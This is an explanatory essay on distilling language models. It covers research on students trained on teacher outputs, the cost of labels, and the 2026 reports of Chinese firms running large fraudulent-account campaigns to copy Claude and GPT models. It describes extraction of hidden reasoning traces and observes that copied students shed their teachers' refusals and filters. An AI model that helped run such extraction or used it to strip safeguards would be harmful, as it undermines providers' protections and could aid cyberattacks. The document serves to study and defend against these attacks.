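### Newer teachers

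Newer models follow written instructions much better than GPT-2 did, which leaves a student less room to improve on its teacher. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, to decide whether tweets contained concrete information about a cyber threat. The prompt defined the category in detail but gave no examples. Llama labelled 11,451 tweets, and the students were four small models already pretrained on cybersecurity texts. The scores are F1 on 400 human-labelled tweets.

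| Student | 1,497 human labels | 11,451 labels from Llama | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-BERT | 95.4 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| CySecBERT | 95.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| SecRoBERTa | 93.5 | 92.4 | 93.9 |
| SecureBERT-2.0 | 94.7 | 92.6 | 94.5 |

Llama's own F1 was 92.25, measured on a different set of 400 tweets from the same collection, so the students trained on its labels did about as well as it did. Their accuracy was at most 1.6 points higher, and chance alone can produce a difference of about 4 points between two separate samples of that size. When Kurniawan and colleagues reduced the number of Llama labels to match the number of human labels, SecRoBERTa's F1 fell to 90.2, two points below Llama's, a gap that chance could also explain.

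Every student did better with the human labels than with nearly eight times as many from Llama. Adding Llama's labels to the human ones lowered the scores of three of the four students. Machine labels are more useful when there are few human ones. In *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025), adding a language model's labels to a small human-labelled set cut the student's average error by 5.1 points. Weighting those labels by how the student responded to them in training cut it by another 4.3 points.

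Requiring several models to agree is another way to clean the labels. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) trained models to match texts to accounting regulations, using either 1,616 human-labelled pairs or 4,930 pairs on which three language models agreed. Models trained on the human labels did better on regulations that appeared in training, and those trained on the machine labels did better on new ones, but the differences were at most four regulations, too few to show which source is better.

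The tweet experiment suggests that when a prompt can state the category precisely, stronger teachers leave students little room to beat them. The best student trained on human labels scored only about 3 points higher than Llama, so one trained on Llama's answers has little room to improve on it. This is only one task, though. Llama-3.3-70B dates from 2024 and is far from the strongest model now on sale, and a better teacher would leave even less room.

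When the prompt's definition differs from the annotators', the teacher can make many errors, but imitation doesn't correct them. On Behzadan, an older collection of tweets, Llama found only 63% of the tweets labelled as threats, and its F1 was 71.7. Kurniawan and colleagues think the annotators counted tweets that their own prompt for Llama excluded. If so, the errors are consistent, and a student would copy them. A stronger teacher that followed the same prompt faithfully would also make them. Correcting them requires a new prompt or human labels.

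### What a label costs

Wang and colleagues' human price of 11 cents was for a short text labeled by one ordinary worker. Kang and colleagues put the human price at 13 to 37 cents per label for their six tasks. Labels from GPT-3.5 were only about five times cheaper. For stance classification, which means deciding whether a post supports a claim, a label cost 7.3 cents from GPT-3.5 and 36.4 cents from people. Each prompt contained 32 examples, which under the formula for GPT-3 makes a query 33 times as long as the text being labeled.

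Kang and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 as a labeller on two tasks. On both, spending $200 on its labels produced a worse student than spending $200 on computing to fine-tune the T5 teacher and distil it. On FEVER, a test of factual claims, they started with 5,000 human labels worth $645. Another $101 of computing brought the small student to 74.2%, while reaching 74.0% with human labels alone would have cost another $1,032. An attacker who can afford a few thousand labels may therefore do better with a public teacher than with a paid API.

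Labelling costs rise with the number of questions the model is asked about each text. In 2022, Smith and colleagues estimated that labelling 4,571 text messages with the largest GPT-3 model would cost $8.24 for one question per message and $729 for all 73 questions.

The price of labels from language models has since fallen so far that it hardly matters for short texts. Kurniawan and colleagues paid 1.58 cents for 400 labels from Llama, so all 11,451 cost about 45 cents. At 11 cents a label, two annotators would have charged about $330 for the 1,497 human-labelled tweets, and specialists would have charged more. The human labels raised F1 by between 1.1 and 2.3 points. An attacker who forgoes that gain still needs some human labels to measure the student's performance. Two annotators would charge about $88 to label a test set of 400 tweets, nearly 200 times the cost of all 11,451 Llama labels.

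## Students of general chat models

A classifier trained on a language model's labels has one task, and a few thousand texts can cover most of it. A chat model may have to explain a tax form, repair a program or solve an equation, and an attacker's queries can sample only part of that range. Students now score about as well as their teachers on general conversation, but the grading is too crude to show that they are as good. Better evidence of students surpassing their teachers comes from mathematics and science, where answers can be checked.

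### Early copies of ChatGPT

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, developers began training public models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) examined how well this worked for models such as Meta's LLaMA. The students took on ChatGPT's style and followed instructions better. Crowd workers who rated the answers had trouble seeing any difference in quality between the students and ChatGPT, although the difference was large. The students still fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving, and they improved little on tasks missing from the imitation data.

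Style is easier to copy than knowledge because every answer is an example of the teacher's style. If ChatGPT answers a question about a minor treaty with a date, the student is trained on one date and one more example of a confident, well-organised reply. The student can then answer a question about a different treaty with the same kind of reply but the wrong date.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company could protect its lead by pretraining a powerful base model, since imitation did not make up for a weak one. They also said that if two groups had equally good base models, either could easily copy the other's behaviour. The negative result is now mainly of historical interest, because its students started far behind ChatGPT. Public models have improved much since 2023, and later students started much closer to their teachers.

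### Training a student to pass for its teacher

In plain imitation, the student trains on text the teacher wrote. In use, it must continue its own text, including mistakes it never saw in training. Researchers therefore prefer to train the student on its own answers, a method called on-policy training. This is difficult with a black-box API, which returns the teacher's answer but does not evaluate the student's.

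In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) use a second model, the discriminator, to judge the student's answers. The discriminator learns to tell them from the teacher's. Their teacher was GPT-5-Chat, then ninth on a public leaderboard of chat models. The students were public Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion weights.

The researchers first collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from real chat conversations. They then trained the student on these answers once through, as in plain imitation, while the discriminator *D* learned to give the teacher's answer a higher score than the student's. For each pair of answers, the discriminator minimises

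−log σ(*D*(teacher's answer) − *D*(student's answer)),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). If it scores the teacher's answer 2 and the student's 1, the loss is 0.31. With the scores the other way round, the loss is 1.31.

After this warm-up, the student writes eight answers to each prompt and the discriminator scores them. Reinforcement learning makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The discriminator then trains on the new answers, so it has to find whatever differences from the teacher's answers remain, and the cycle repeats. When the researchers froze the discriminator instead, the student's answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens after about 300 training steps. They no longer resembled the teacher's, but the frozen discriminator gave them high scores.

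The method, generative adversarial distillation, trains the student only to resemble the teacher. It would reach its goal if the student's answers were distributed exactly like the teacher's, because the discriminator could then do no better than guess. Any lead over the teacher would have to come from the student's earlier training, from imperfect copying that happened to help, or from how the researchers measured performance.

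### What GPT-4o's grades can show

Open-ended prompts have no answer key, so Ye, Dong and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, as the judge. GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test prompt, then graded that answer and the tested model's from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The reported score is the tested model's grade as a percentage of the sum of the two grades. A 9 against GPT-4o's 8 gives 52.9, and equal grades give 50. The table shows results for the student with 14 billion weights.

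| Test (number of prompts) | GPT-5-Chat | Student before training | Plain imitation | Adversarial distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS (500) | 51.7 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Dolly (500) | 49.8 | 49.1 | 48.2 | 50.4 |
| SelfInst (252) | 49.7 | 49.4 | 49.4 | 51.1 |
| Vicuna (80) | 49.9 | 50.0 | 49.7 | 51.6 |

The student ended 0.4 to 1.7 points above its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on all four tests, and Ye, Dong and colleagues describe it as "comparable to its teacher" on LMSYS, the test closest to the training data. But before training on GPT-5-Chat's answers, the student was already within 1.7 points of it on every test and 0.1 points ahead on Vicuna. It is much more plausible that GPT-4o's grades don't reflect most of the difference between the two models than that a small public model was nearly GPT-5-Chat's equal from the start, especially as GPT-5-Chat itself scored slightly below GPT-4o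 on three of the tests.

Ye, Dong and colleagues also trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on answers from the untrained Qwen model in the table. This student scored 49.9 on Dolly and 50.5 on SelfInst, while the same Llama model trained on GPT-5-Chat's answers scored 48.8 and 49.5. GPT-5-Chat is the better teacher, so its student's lower scores also suggest that the grades do not track ability closely.

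Length may account for part of the student's lead. The student's answers were 33% longer than GPT-5-Chat's on LMSYS and 77% longer on Dolly, and the grading instructions given to GPT-4o listed level of detail as a merit. The students trained by plain imitation wrote answers about as long as the teacher's and got lower grades. This test cannot separate the effect of length from that of quality, since longer answers can also be better.

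The choice of the final student could also have raised its score. Ye, Dong and colleagues saved a copy of the student every 50 steps, or about 32 copies during the adversarial stage, and picked the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those with answers of acceptable length. If all 32 were equally good and their scores varied independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best would score about 0.4 above the average, which is the student's whole lead on LMSYS. The researchers did not select the teacher from multiple copies in this way. The size of this effect depends on whether they used the test prompts or others to choose the student, which they don't specify.

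A judge model is more useful for comparing two versions of the same student, since many of its biases then affect both. Human raters' preferences support its grades in these comparisons. In almost all of them, the raters preferred the adversarially trained student to the untrained or plainly imitating one more than half the time, and preferred the other model less than 30% of the time. The raters did not compare any student with GPT-5-Chat. Their preferences might not have been reliable there either, because people can miss factual errors in fluent prose, as the crowd workers of 2023 did. If one answer gives the right dose of a medicine in a sentence and another gives the wrong dose in three careful paragraphs, a judge needs to know the dose to grade them properly.

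### The same result with less training

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, dispensed with the discriminator. They collected the student's own answer to each prompt before any training and paired it with GPT-5-Chat's answer. After a short warm-up on the teacher's answers, they trained the student to prefer the teacher's answer in each pair, using a standard method called direct preference optimisation. Let *r*⁺ be how much more likely the teacher's answer has become since the warm-up, as a ratio, and *r*⁻ the same for the student's old answer. The loss is

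−log σ(β log *r*⁺ − β log *r*⁻),

where β controls how strongly the method penalises movement away from the warmed-up model. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of the teacher's answer relative to the student's old one. The student therefore learns both what to write and which of its own habits to drop.

Training a student with 7 billion weights took about 4 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 40 for the adversarial method. The best student, the Llama model with 8 billion weights, scored 51.8 on LMSYS and 49.9 on Dolly, a tenth of a point above GPT-5-Chat on each, and led by about two points on SelfInst and Vicuna. The judge was again GPT-4o, so the doubts about the earlier grades apply here too. Chen and colleagues took the scores for the untrained and adversarially trained students from the earlier paper, and GPT-5-Chat's scores are identical in both papers. The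 differences of a tenth of a point on LMSYS and Dolly are not evidence of a lead, because they compare results from separate experiments.

SODA assumes that the teacher's answer is better than the student's. Suppose the teacher is right on 80% of questions and the student on 60%, and their mistakes are independent. On 12% of questions, the student is right and the teacher is wrong, so the training pushes the student away from the correct answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption weakens as students grow, and suggest that it may fail for a student with 72 billion weights. Even small students showed signs of this when the researchers replaced their old answers with new ones generated partway through training. Scores fell by 0.7 to 1.7 points, which the researchers attribute to the new answers no longer being clearly worse than the teacher's.

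### A student that nobody can tell from its teacher

A stricter test of copying is whether anyone can tell which model wrote an answer. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, defines this as a game. A hidden coin toss selects the teacher or the student, and an adversary sends the chosen model up to *q* prompts, then guesses which one replied. The adversary's advantage is how far its chance of guessing correctly is from one half. The student is indistinguishable up to ε if no adversary of a stated kind, with a stated amount of computing, has an advantage above ε.

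Hasan tested small open models, with teachers of 3 billion parameters and students of 0.5 and 1 billion. The students trained on answers to 4,000 prompts in ten categories, from coding to ambiguous requests. Training raised the similarity in meaning between the Qwen student's answers and its teacher's from 0.788 to 0.862, where 1 means identical. A judge model that saw both answers to a prompt identified the teacher's 65.8% of the time before training and 58.1% afterwards, so its advantage over guessing fell from 15.8 to 8.1 percentage points. The remaining advantage was clearest in formatting, technical questions, coding and prompts with typing errors or other noise.

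Those percentages cover only prompts on which the judge chose the same answer after the two answers swapped places. After training, it did so on 53% of prompts. The judge was a small model, so this is weak evidence about GPT-4o, but it shows why the effect of answer order needs checking when a model does the grading.

Indistinguishability is a measure of agreement, and it conflicts with surpassing the teacher. Suppose the adversary has the answer key to one question and guesses "student" if the reply is right and "teacher" if it is wrong. With student accuracy *a* and teacher accuracy *b*, it guesses correctly with probability

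½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*).

A student that leads its teacher by 20 points thus gives this adversary an advantage of 0.10. If no adversary with the key can achieve an advantage above 0.05, the student leads by at most 10 points. Training a student to be indistinguishable from its teacher therefore limits how much it can outperform the teacher.

### The teacher as examiner

An attacker can ask the teacher to grade the student's answers instead of training the student to sound like the teacher. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The student was Qwen3-4B, a public model with 4 billion weights, and the main teacher was GPT-5.2, which they could access only through its API.

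For each problem, the teacher writes four answers and the student writes eight. The teacher compares the two groups and writes 4 to 12 yes/no criteria, each weighted from 1 to 5, that target what the student's answers lack. In a separate step, it marks each of the student's answers against the criteria without being told which model wrote it. The reward for each answer is the weighted share of criteria it meets, and reinforcement learning trains the student to increase that reward.

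One problem asks when *n*³ + 3*n*² + 2*n* + 1 is divisible by 2024. The answer is never, because the first three terms equal *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2), which is always even, so the expression is odd. One student answer factorised the expression and reasoned coherently but missed the general argument about odd and even numbers. It met criteria worth 17 of 22 points, or 0.77. Another invented a derivation, guessed 337, and earned only the 5 points for stating a final answer, or 0.23. When the teacher instead gave each answer a single overall grade, the two got 0.70 and 0.55.

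The table gives the student's average accuracy on four sets of competition problems when it answers without first writing out long reasoning. Hong and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the teacher in one set of experiments and Qwen3-30B-A3B in another. Qwen3-30B-A3B is open-weight, so they could also use its internal scores.

| Training of the student | Open-weight teacher | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 15.6% |
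| Plain imitation | 17.3% | – |
| Adversarial distillation | – | 19.5% |
| Matching the teacher's token probabilities | 32.8% | – |
| One overall grade per answer | – | 46.7% |
| Rubric | 45.9% | 49.3% |
| The teacher itself | 56.5% | 62.3% |

Plain imitation closed only 4% of the gap to the open-weight teacher, while having the teacher grade with a rubric closed 74%. Most of that gain came from the grading itself, since a single overall grade did nearly as well as the rubric. Adversarial distillation, which had matched GPT-5-Chat on conversation, added only about four points to the student's mathematics score. Hong and colleagues suggest that the discriminator could tell the two models' solutions apart so easily that its scores no longer distinguished the student's better attempts from its worse ones.

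Marking student answers against a rubric helps because the marks track correctness better than resemblance to the teacher does. The rubric ranked a correct student answer above an incorrect one about 90% of the time. The open-weight teacher's probabilities for the text did so only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. The teacher can assign a lower probability to a correct solution in an unfamiliar style than to a wrong one in a familiar style.

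Much of the 34-point gain may have come from bringing out abilities the student already had, as in OpenAI's experiments with weak teachers. Before any of this training, Qwen3-4B averaged 53.0% when it wrote out long reasoning before answering, more than the rubric-trained student scored without long reasoning. With long reasoning, rubric training raised that average to 59.4%, compared with 62.3% for GPT-5.2.

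In that mode, the student beat its teacher on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), by 68.75% to 67.08%. The contest has 30 problems, so the lead equals half a problem. On the other three sets, the student scored 3 to 5 points lower than the teacher.

Plain imitation does not always produce a weak student either. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a model with 70 billion weights on the output of its own reasoning model, R1. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Microsoft, 2025) lists scores on the 2025 AIME of 51.5% for the student and 70.4% for R1. The student was capable, but it trailed R1 on all seven tests in the comparison.

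### Passing the teacher where answers can be checked

If an attacker can check answers without the teacher's help, the student need not learn the teacher's mistakes. Mathematics problems often have known answers, and tests can show whether a program works. The attacker can ask the teacher for several solutions to each problem and discard those that fail the check.

Suppose the teacher solves a certain kind of problem in 30% of its attempts. If the attacker collects eight independent attempts at each problem, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. The attacker can therefore collect a correct solution to 94% of these problems. A student trained on these solutions imitates only the teacher's successes, so if it learns well, it can become more reliable than the teacher.

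Filtering leaves no examples of problems that the teacher never solves, so the training data lacks the hardest material. It also keeps solutions that reach the right result by a faulty argument. Even after filtering, the student sees only what the teacher can do on a good attempt.

Reinforcement learning removes that last limit, because the student produces the solutions and training reinforces those that pass the check. If two of its eight attempts at a problem are correct, and correct attempts earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The student becomes more likely to repeat its correct solutions, including any the teacher would not have found.

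If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and the student learns nothing from that problem. Imitation is therefore still useful as a first step, because it can bring the student to the point where some attempts succeed and reinforcement learning can take over. Hong and colleagues did not test a student trained by reinforcement learning using only an answer key, so their results don't show how much of the gain required GPT-5.2.

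Microsoft's phi-4 is the best-known general model reported to have beaten its teacher. According to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), it outscored GPT-4o on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and had permission to train on GPT-4o's output, so this was ordinary distillation rather than an imitation attack. Microsoft also pretrained phi-4 on web pages, computer code and text written by language models, so an attacker who only collected GPT-4o's answers should not expect the same result.

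Phi-4 was much less impressive outside the areas where Microsoft had concentrated its training data. Its weakest scores were on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, DROP, which tests reading, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions about its answer. *Phi-4 Technical Report* disputes that the SimpleQA and DROP scores reflect the model's quality, and says Microsoft deliberately accepted a lower SimpleQA score to improve the user experience. It concedes that IFEval exposed a real weakness, and explains that the synthetic training data did not focus on strict instruction following.

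A successor followed in April 2025. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* gives Phi-4-reasoning-plus 78.0% on the 2025 AIME, against 71.4% for OpenAI's o1 and 82.5% for o3-mini at its highest setting. These scores are averages over repeated runs on the same 30 problems, with a standard deviation of about five points between runs. The order was clearer on GPQA's hardest subset, whose questions depend more on scientific knowledge. Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 69.3%, o1 76.7% and o3-mini 77.7%.

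### Why general tasks are harder to win

Unlike a sentiment classifier for financial news, a general chat model needs many skills, and these do not improve together, even when the model beats its teacher at mathematics. The rubric raised Qwen3-4B's average mathematics score by more than 30 points when the model answered directly. Hong and colleagues also trained the student on 20,000 science examples with the same teacher and method, but its GPQA score rose only from 35.7% to 36.5%, compared with 78.7% for GPT-5.2. A plausible reason is that competition problems mostly require methods the student has already seen, while the science questions also require facts that a model with 4 billion weights may not hold. The students of 2023 also had trouble with facts.

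General tasks also spread an attacker's queries over many kinds of text. For one kind of text, a few thousand queries can give a student many similar examples from which to average out the teacher's mistakes. Hasan's 4,000 training prompts included only a few hundred per category. Going from 500 to 4,000 queries raised the similarity between student and teacher only from 0.834 to 0.863. Choosing the prompts on which student and teacher disagreed most worked no better than choosing at random from every category.

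Coverage is even harder when a model acts in many steps, because each action determines its next input. In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) trained small models to carry out tasks on websites, such as ordering several products and reporting the confirmation codes. The teacher, GPT-5.5, completed 70.9% of the test tasks. A student with 4 billion weights completed 1.0% before training and 29.8% after imitating the teacher's successful attempts. One wrong click could take the student to a page the teacher had never visited, where it had no example to follow.

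Small differences in accuracy at each step also compound over a task. If a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that is right 98.3% of the time at each step completes 71% of tasks, while one that is right 95.6% of the time completes 41%.

These tasks have an outside check, since the website shows whether the order went through, but the check alone did not bring the student level with its teacher. Reinforcement learning on success or failure reached 30.4%, hardly more than imitation. A student that succeeds on 1% of its attempts will fail all eight attempts at a typical task 92% of the time and get no training signal from it. Even after imitation, a single pass-or-fail result at the end of a long task does not show which step went wrong.

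Ishmam and Marino got better results by giving the student's failed attempts to GPT-5.5, which found the first mistake in each and rewrote everything from that point on in the student's style. The rewrites covered the pages where the student went wrong, and raised its success rate to 41.1%. With Claude Opus 5 as the editor, the rate was 33.3%. On live websites, no student completed more than 8% of the tasks.

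## The copying campaigns reported in 2026 and what secrecy protects

In laboratory tests, researchers know which teacher a student learned from and can score both models. In 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, reported that outsiders were collecting their chat models' answers on a large scale. Anthropic and OpenAI named Chinese competitors and described the suspicious accounts in some detail, but published far less about the student models.

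### The accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers |
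| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use by agents |

Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses and request metadata. In some cases, other firms had seen the same activity. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic detected its campaign, and after Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

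DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges. In some of them, it had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which produced a reward for reinforcement learning rather than text to imitate. Hong and colleagues used GPT-5.2 in much the same way.

Google has reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, close in size to DeepSeek's. OpenAI's complaints go back further, to January 2025, when BGR covered its first charge against DeepSeek in *OpenAI says it has evidence DeepSeek used ChatGPT to train its AI*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to obtain its models' hidden reasoning traces. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious requests on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI linked more than 15,000 users to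 similar activity and had stopped it by 28 July. It attributed a core cluster to individuals associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether everyone involved belonged to one operation.

In September, Anthropic also accused Moonshot of relaying almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, Tom's Hardware reports in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Real customers' requests are the ideal texts for training a student to serve those customers, but relaying them does not show that Moonshot trained on the answers.

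### The replies and the outside evidence

Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said then that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* gives 16 July as K3's release date, eight days before the peak that OpenAI described. Traffic at the peak therefore cannot have helped train the 16 July version, though it could have helped train a later one.

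China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on 9 September. The ministry said they had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

Outsiders cannot check who ran the accounts without the companies' records. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. Just Security, a law and policy journal, treats OpenAI's disclosures to a congressional committee about DeepSeek as corroboration of Anthropic's account, though OpenAI has the same commercial interest in the matter as Anthropic.

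The US government supports the accusations. In September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. It is unclear how much the agencies relied on the US companies' own findings.

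Some details in the agencies' advisory are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so DeepSeek could have used it only for later versions. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which anyone can distill without a fraudulent account because OpenAI makes its weights freely available.

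The most independent evidence comes from academic and industry researchers who extracted hidden reasoning traces from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before the companies took countermeasures. According to The Indian Express, in *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, they then looked for signs of copying by giving open-weight models the first few words of a captured trace and comparing what followed, using 90 questions. For some prompts, Kimi K3 wrote text strikingly similar to the traces of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, by the American company Thinking Machines, did not resemble Claude in this way.

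The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". K3 could have picked up the resemblance from public text written by Claude, or from another model that had learned from Claude. But two other reasoning models lacked the resemblance, which makes it harder to explain as a trait all reasoning models share.

### No score for a student against its teacher

Anthropic's February report gives no score for any of the suspected students, and the press accounts of OpenAI's September statement mention none. To show that copying made a student better than its teacher, a study would need both models' scores on the same test. It would also need the score of a student trained the same way but without the copied answers, because the companies suspected of copying also train on their own data.

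The NSA and its partners nevertheless call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development, an inference from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. The number of queries is a poor measure of their effect. Ye, Dong and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts, more than the number of exchanges DeepSeek had with Claude, yet plain imitation of those answers changed the grades of their largest student model by less than one point. However, the grades were too crude to detect modest improvements, and DeepSeek may have chosen its queries better.

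The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. But even at $1 each, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted would have cost only $150,000, less than 3% of the published figure. The agencies' objection makes most sense if they mean the cost of producing equally good data without a teacher, which could be far higher.

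### What exact reasoning traces add

OpenAI has tested how much exact reasoning traces add to what a student can learn from ordinary output. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes training copies of one pretrained model on a teacher's work. The baseline student saw what a customer normally sees: the final answer, a summary of the reasoning and the teacher's tool use. The other student saw the teacher's exact reasoning traces.

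The Spanish news site OKDIARIO reports in *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* that the study's tasks came from programming and defensive cybersecurity. After fine-tuning, the student that had seen the exact traces usually did better than the one that had seen only summaries. After further training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computation tested. With less computation, the student that had seen only summaries did better.

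Asianet Newsable, in *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, reports that the further training was reinforcement learning and that the computation was the amount available when the student answers. It says the advantage persisted at "higher inference budgets" but does not mention that the order reversed at lower ones. Neither account gives the students' scores, so readers cannot tell whether the differences were large or how either student compared with the teacher.

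One possible reason for the reversal is that exact traces teach a student to reason at length, which helps only if the student has room to finish. Reinforcement learning also lets a student find its own way to solve problems, so what it first imitated matters less. Javaheri and colleagues similarly found that reinforcement learning undid most of the harm from deliberately altered traces.

OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The result supports this security concern better than a commercial one. Someone attacking a valuable target may be willing to pay for the largest budget, where the exact traces still helped. A company that answers millions of ordinary questions wants to spend little on each, and at small budgets the summaries that OpenAI gives every customer would have worked better than the exact traces.

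The study compares two kinds of teacher output that both include some account of the reasoning, so it cannot show what a student model would lose if customers received only final answers. Removing the summaries might hinder copying more, but customers use them to check the model's work.

OpenAI had not previously hidden its models' reasoning traces well. In its own tests, automated attackers trying to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If each attempt yields at most one trace, 10,000 attempts at these rates would produce up to about 5,400 traces from the older model and about 20 from the newer one.

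### Weights, data, reasoning and answers

A company can keep its weights, training data and reasoning traces secret, but it can't sell answers without revealing them. The secret material and the answers differ in value to a competitor.

Someone who steals the weights gets the whole teacher model at once, including skills that no set of queries would have sampled. They need no training run, and the provider has no account to ban. But the stolen model costs as much to host as the original. The thief can also use it to label unlimited texts for training a smaller student, paying only for the computation.

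Training data is slower to use because the competitor still has to train a model, but that model can improve on the teacher when one trained on the teacher's answers often cannot. On Xu and colleagues' financial texts, for example, the model trained on human labels beat every student trained on teachers' answers. A company's labels for a specialised task may therefore be a more valuable secret than its weights, at least to a competitor that wants to do the same task. The labels also remain useful when a better public model appears, because anyone who holds them can use them to train that model.

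Copying takes time, and a competitor cannot start collecting answers until the teacher is on sale. If collecting, training and testing take three months and the provider releases a better model every four months, the student can match the provider's best model for only one month in four. MiniMax's quick switch to the newest Claude fits this, because answers lose value when a better teacher appears. The agencies say that copying makes development significantly shorter and cheaper, but their summary gives no figure for either.

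The price of the answers is unlikely to stop a large company from copying a model. If each exchange cost five cents, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have cost $650,000. The agencies say Chinese companies pay less than the normal rate by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argues that distillation mattered more before companies expanded reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning then accounted for more of a model's improvement. He also notes that strong open-weight models can now serve as teachers. A competitor can learn from one of those instead of Claude or GPT, so hiding the reasoning of Claude and GPT protects less.

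In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained a student model for financial reasoning on answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash. They work for CTGT, a company that sells such models. The student improved, but a model trained on its own answers reached the same score, so the stronger teacher's answers had no extra value in this case.

Their work also shows that a specialised model's low cost can make it attractive even if it is hardly more accurate. CTGT's version of GPT-OSS-120B scored 83.61% on a financial test, and Kimi K3 scored 81.93%. Those percentages are consistent with a test of 238 problems, which would make the lead four problems. But Yu and colleagues put the CTGT model's cost per query at 1/160 of K3's. K3 was not the teacher, so this is not a case of a student beating its teacher.

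### Safeguards that do not carry over

Anthropic and OpenAI warn that a copy may have the teacher's skills without its safeguards. A student learns from the answers it sees, so a collection of solved programming problems gives it few examples of when to refuse. The student also does not acquire the filters that check requests and answers, because they are separate from the model.

Yu and colleagues found a similar loss of censorship. They estimated that DeepSeek V4 Flash censored questions sensitive to China 45 points more heavily than comparable ones. Students trained on its financial answers stayed at the censorship level of the American model they started from. This shows that skill can transfer without the teacher's restrictions, but because the training texts were about finance, it does not show what would happen if a copier asked about politics or weapons.

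A student model keeps whatever safeguards its starting model had, unless training weakens them, and its developer can add more. Adding them is an extra cost for a company selling to banks or hospitals. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack would prefer a student without safeguards, and an API provider cannot restore them once the student's weights are public.

### When a copy pays for itself

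Suppose a company buys 50,000 answers a month at 2 cents each and considers training a student to replace the service. It would spend $2,000 on 100,000 answers for training data, $3,000 on training and $1,000 on human labels to test the result. Hosting the student would cost half a cent per answer, saving 1.5 cents each time. The company would recover its $6,000 after 400,000 answers, or eight months.

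| Assumption | One-off cost | Saving per answer | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student as accurate as the service | $6,000 | 1.5 cents | 8 months |
| Student 1 point less accurate | $6,000 | 0.5 cents | 24 months |
| Student 1 point more accurate | $6,000 | 2.5 cents | 4.8 months |
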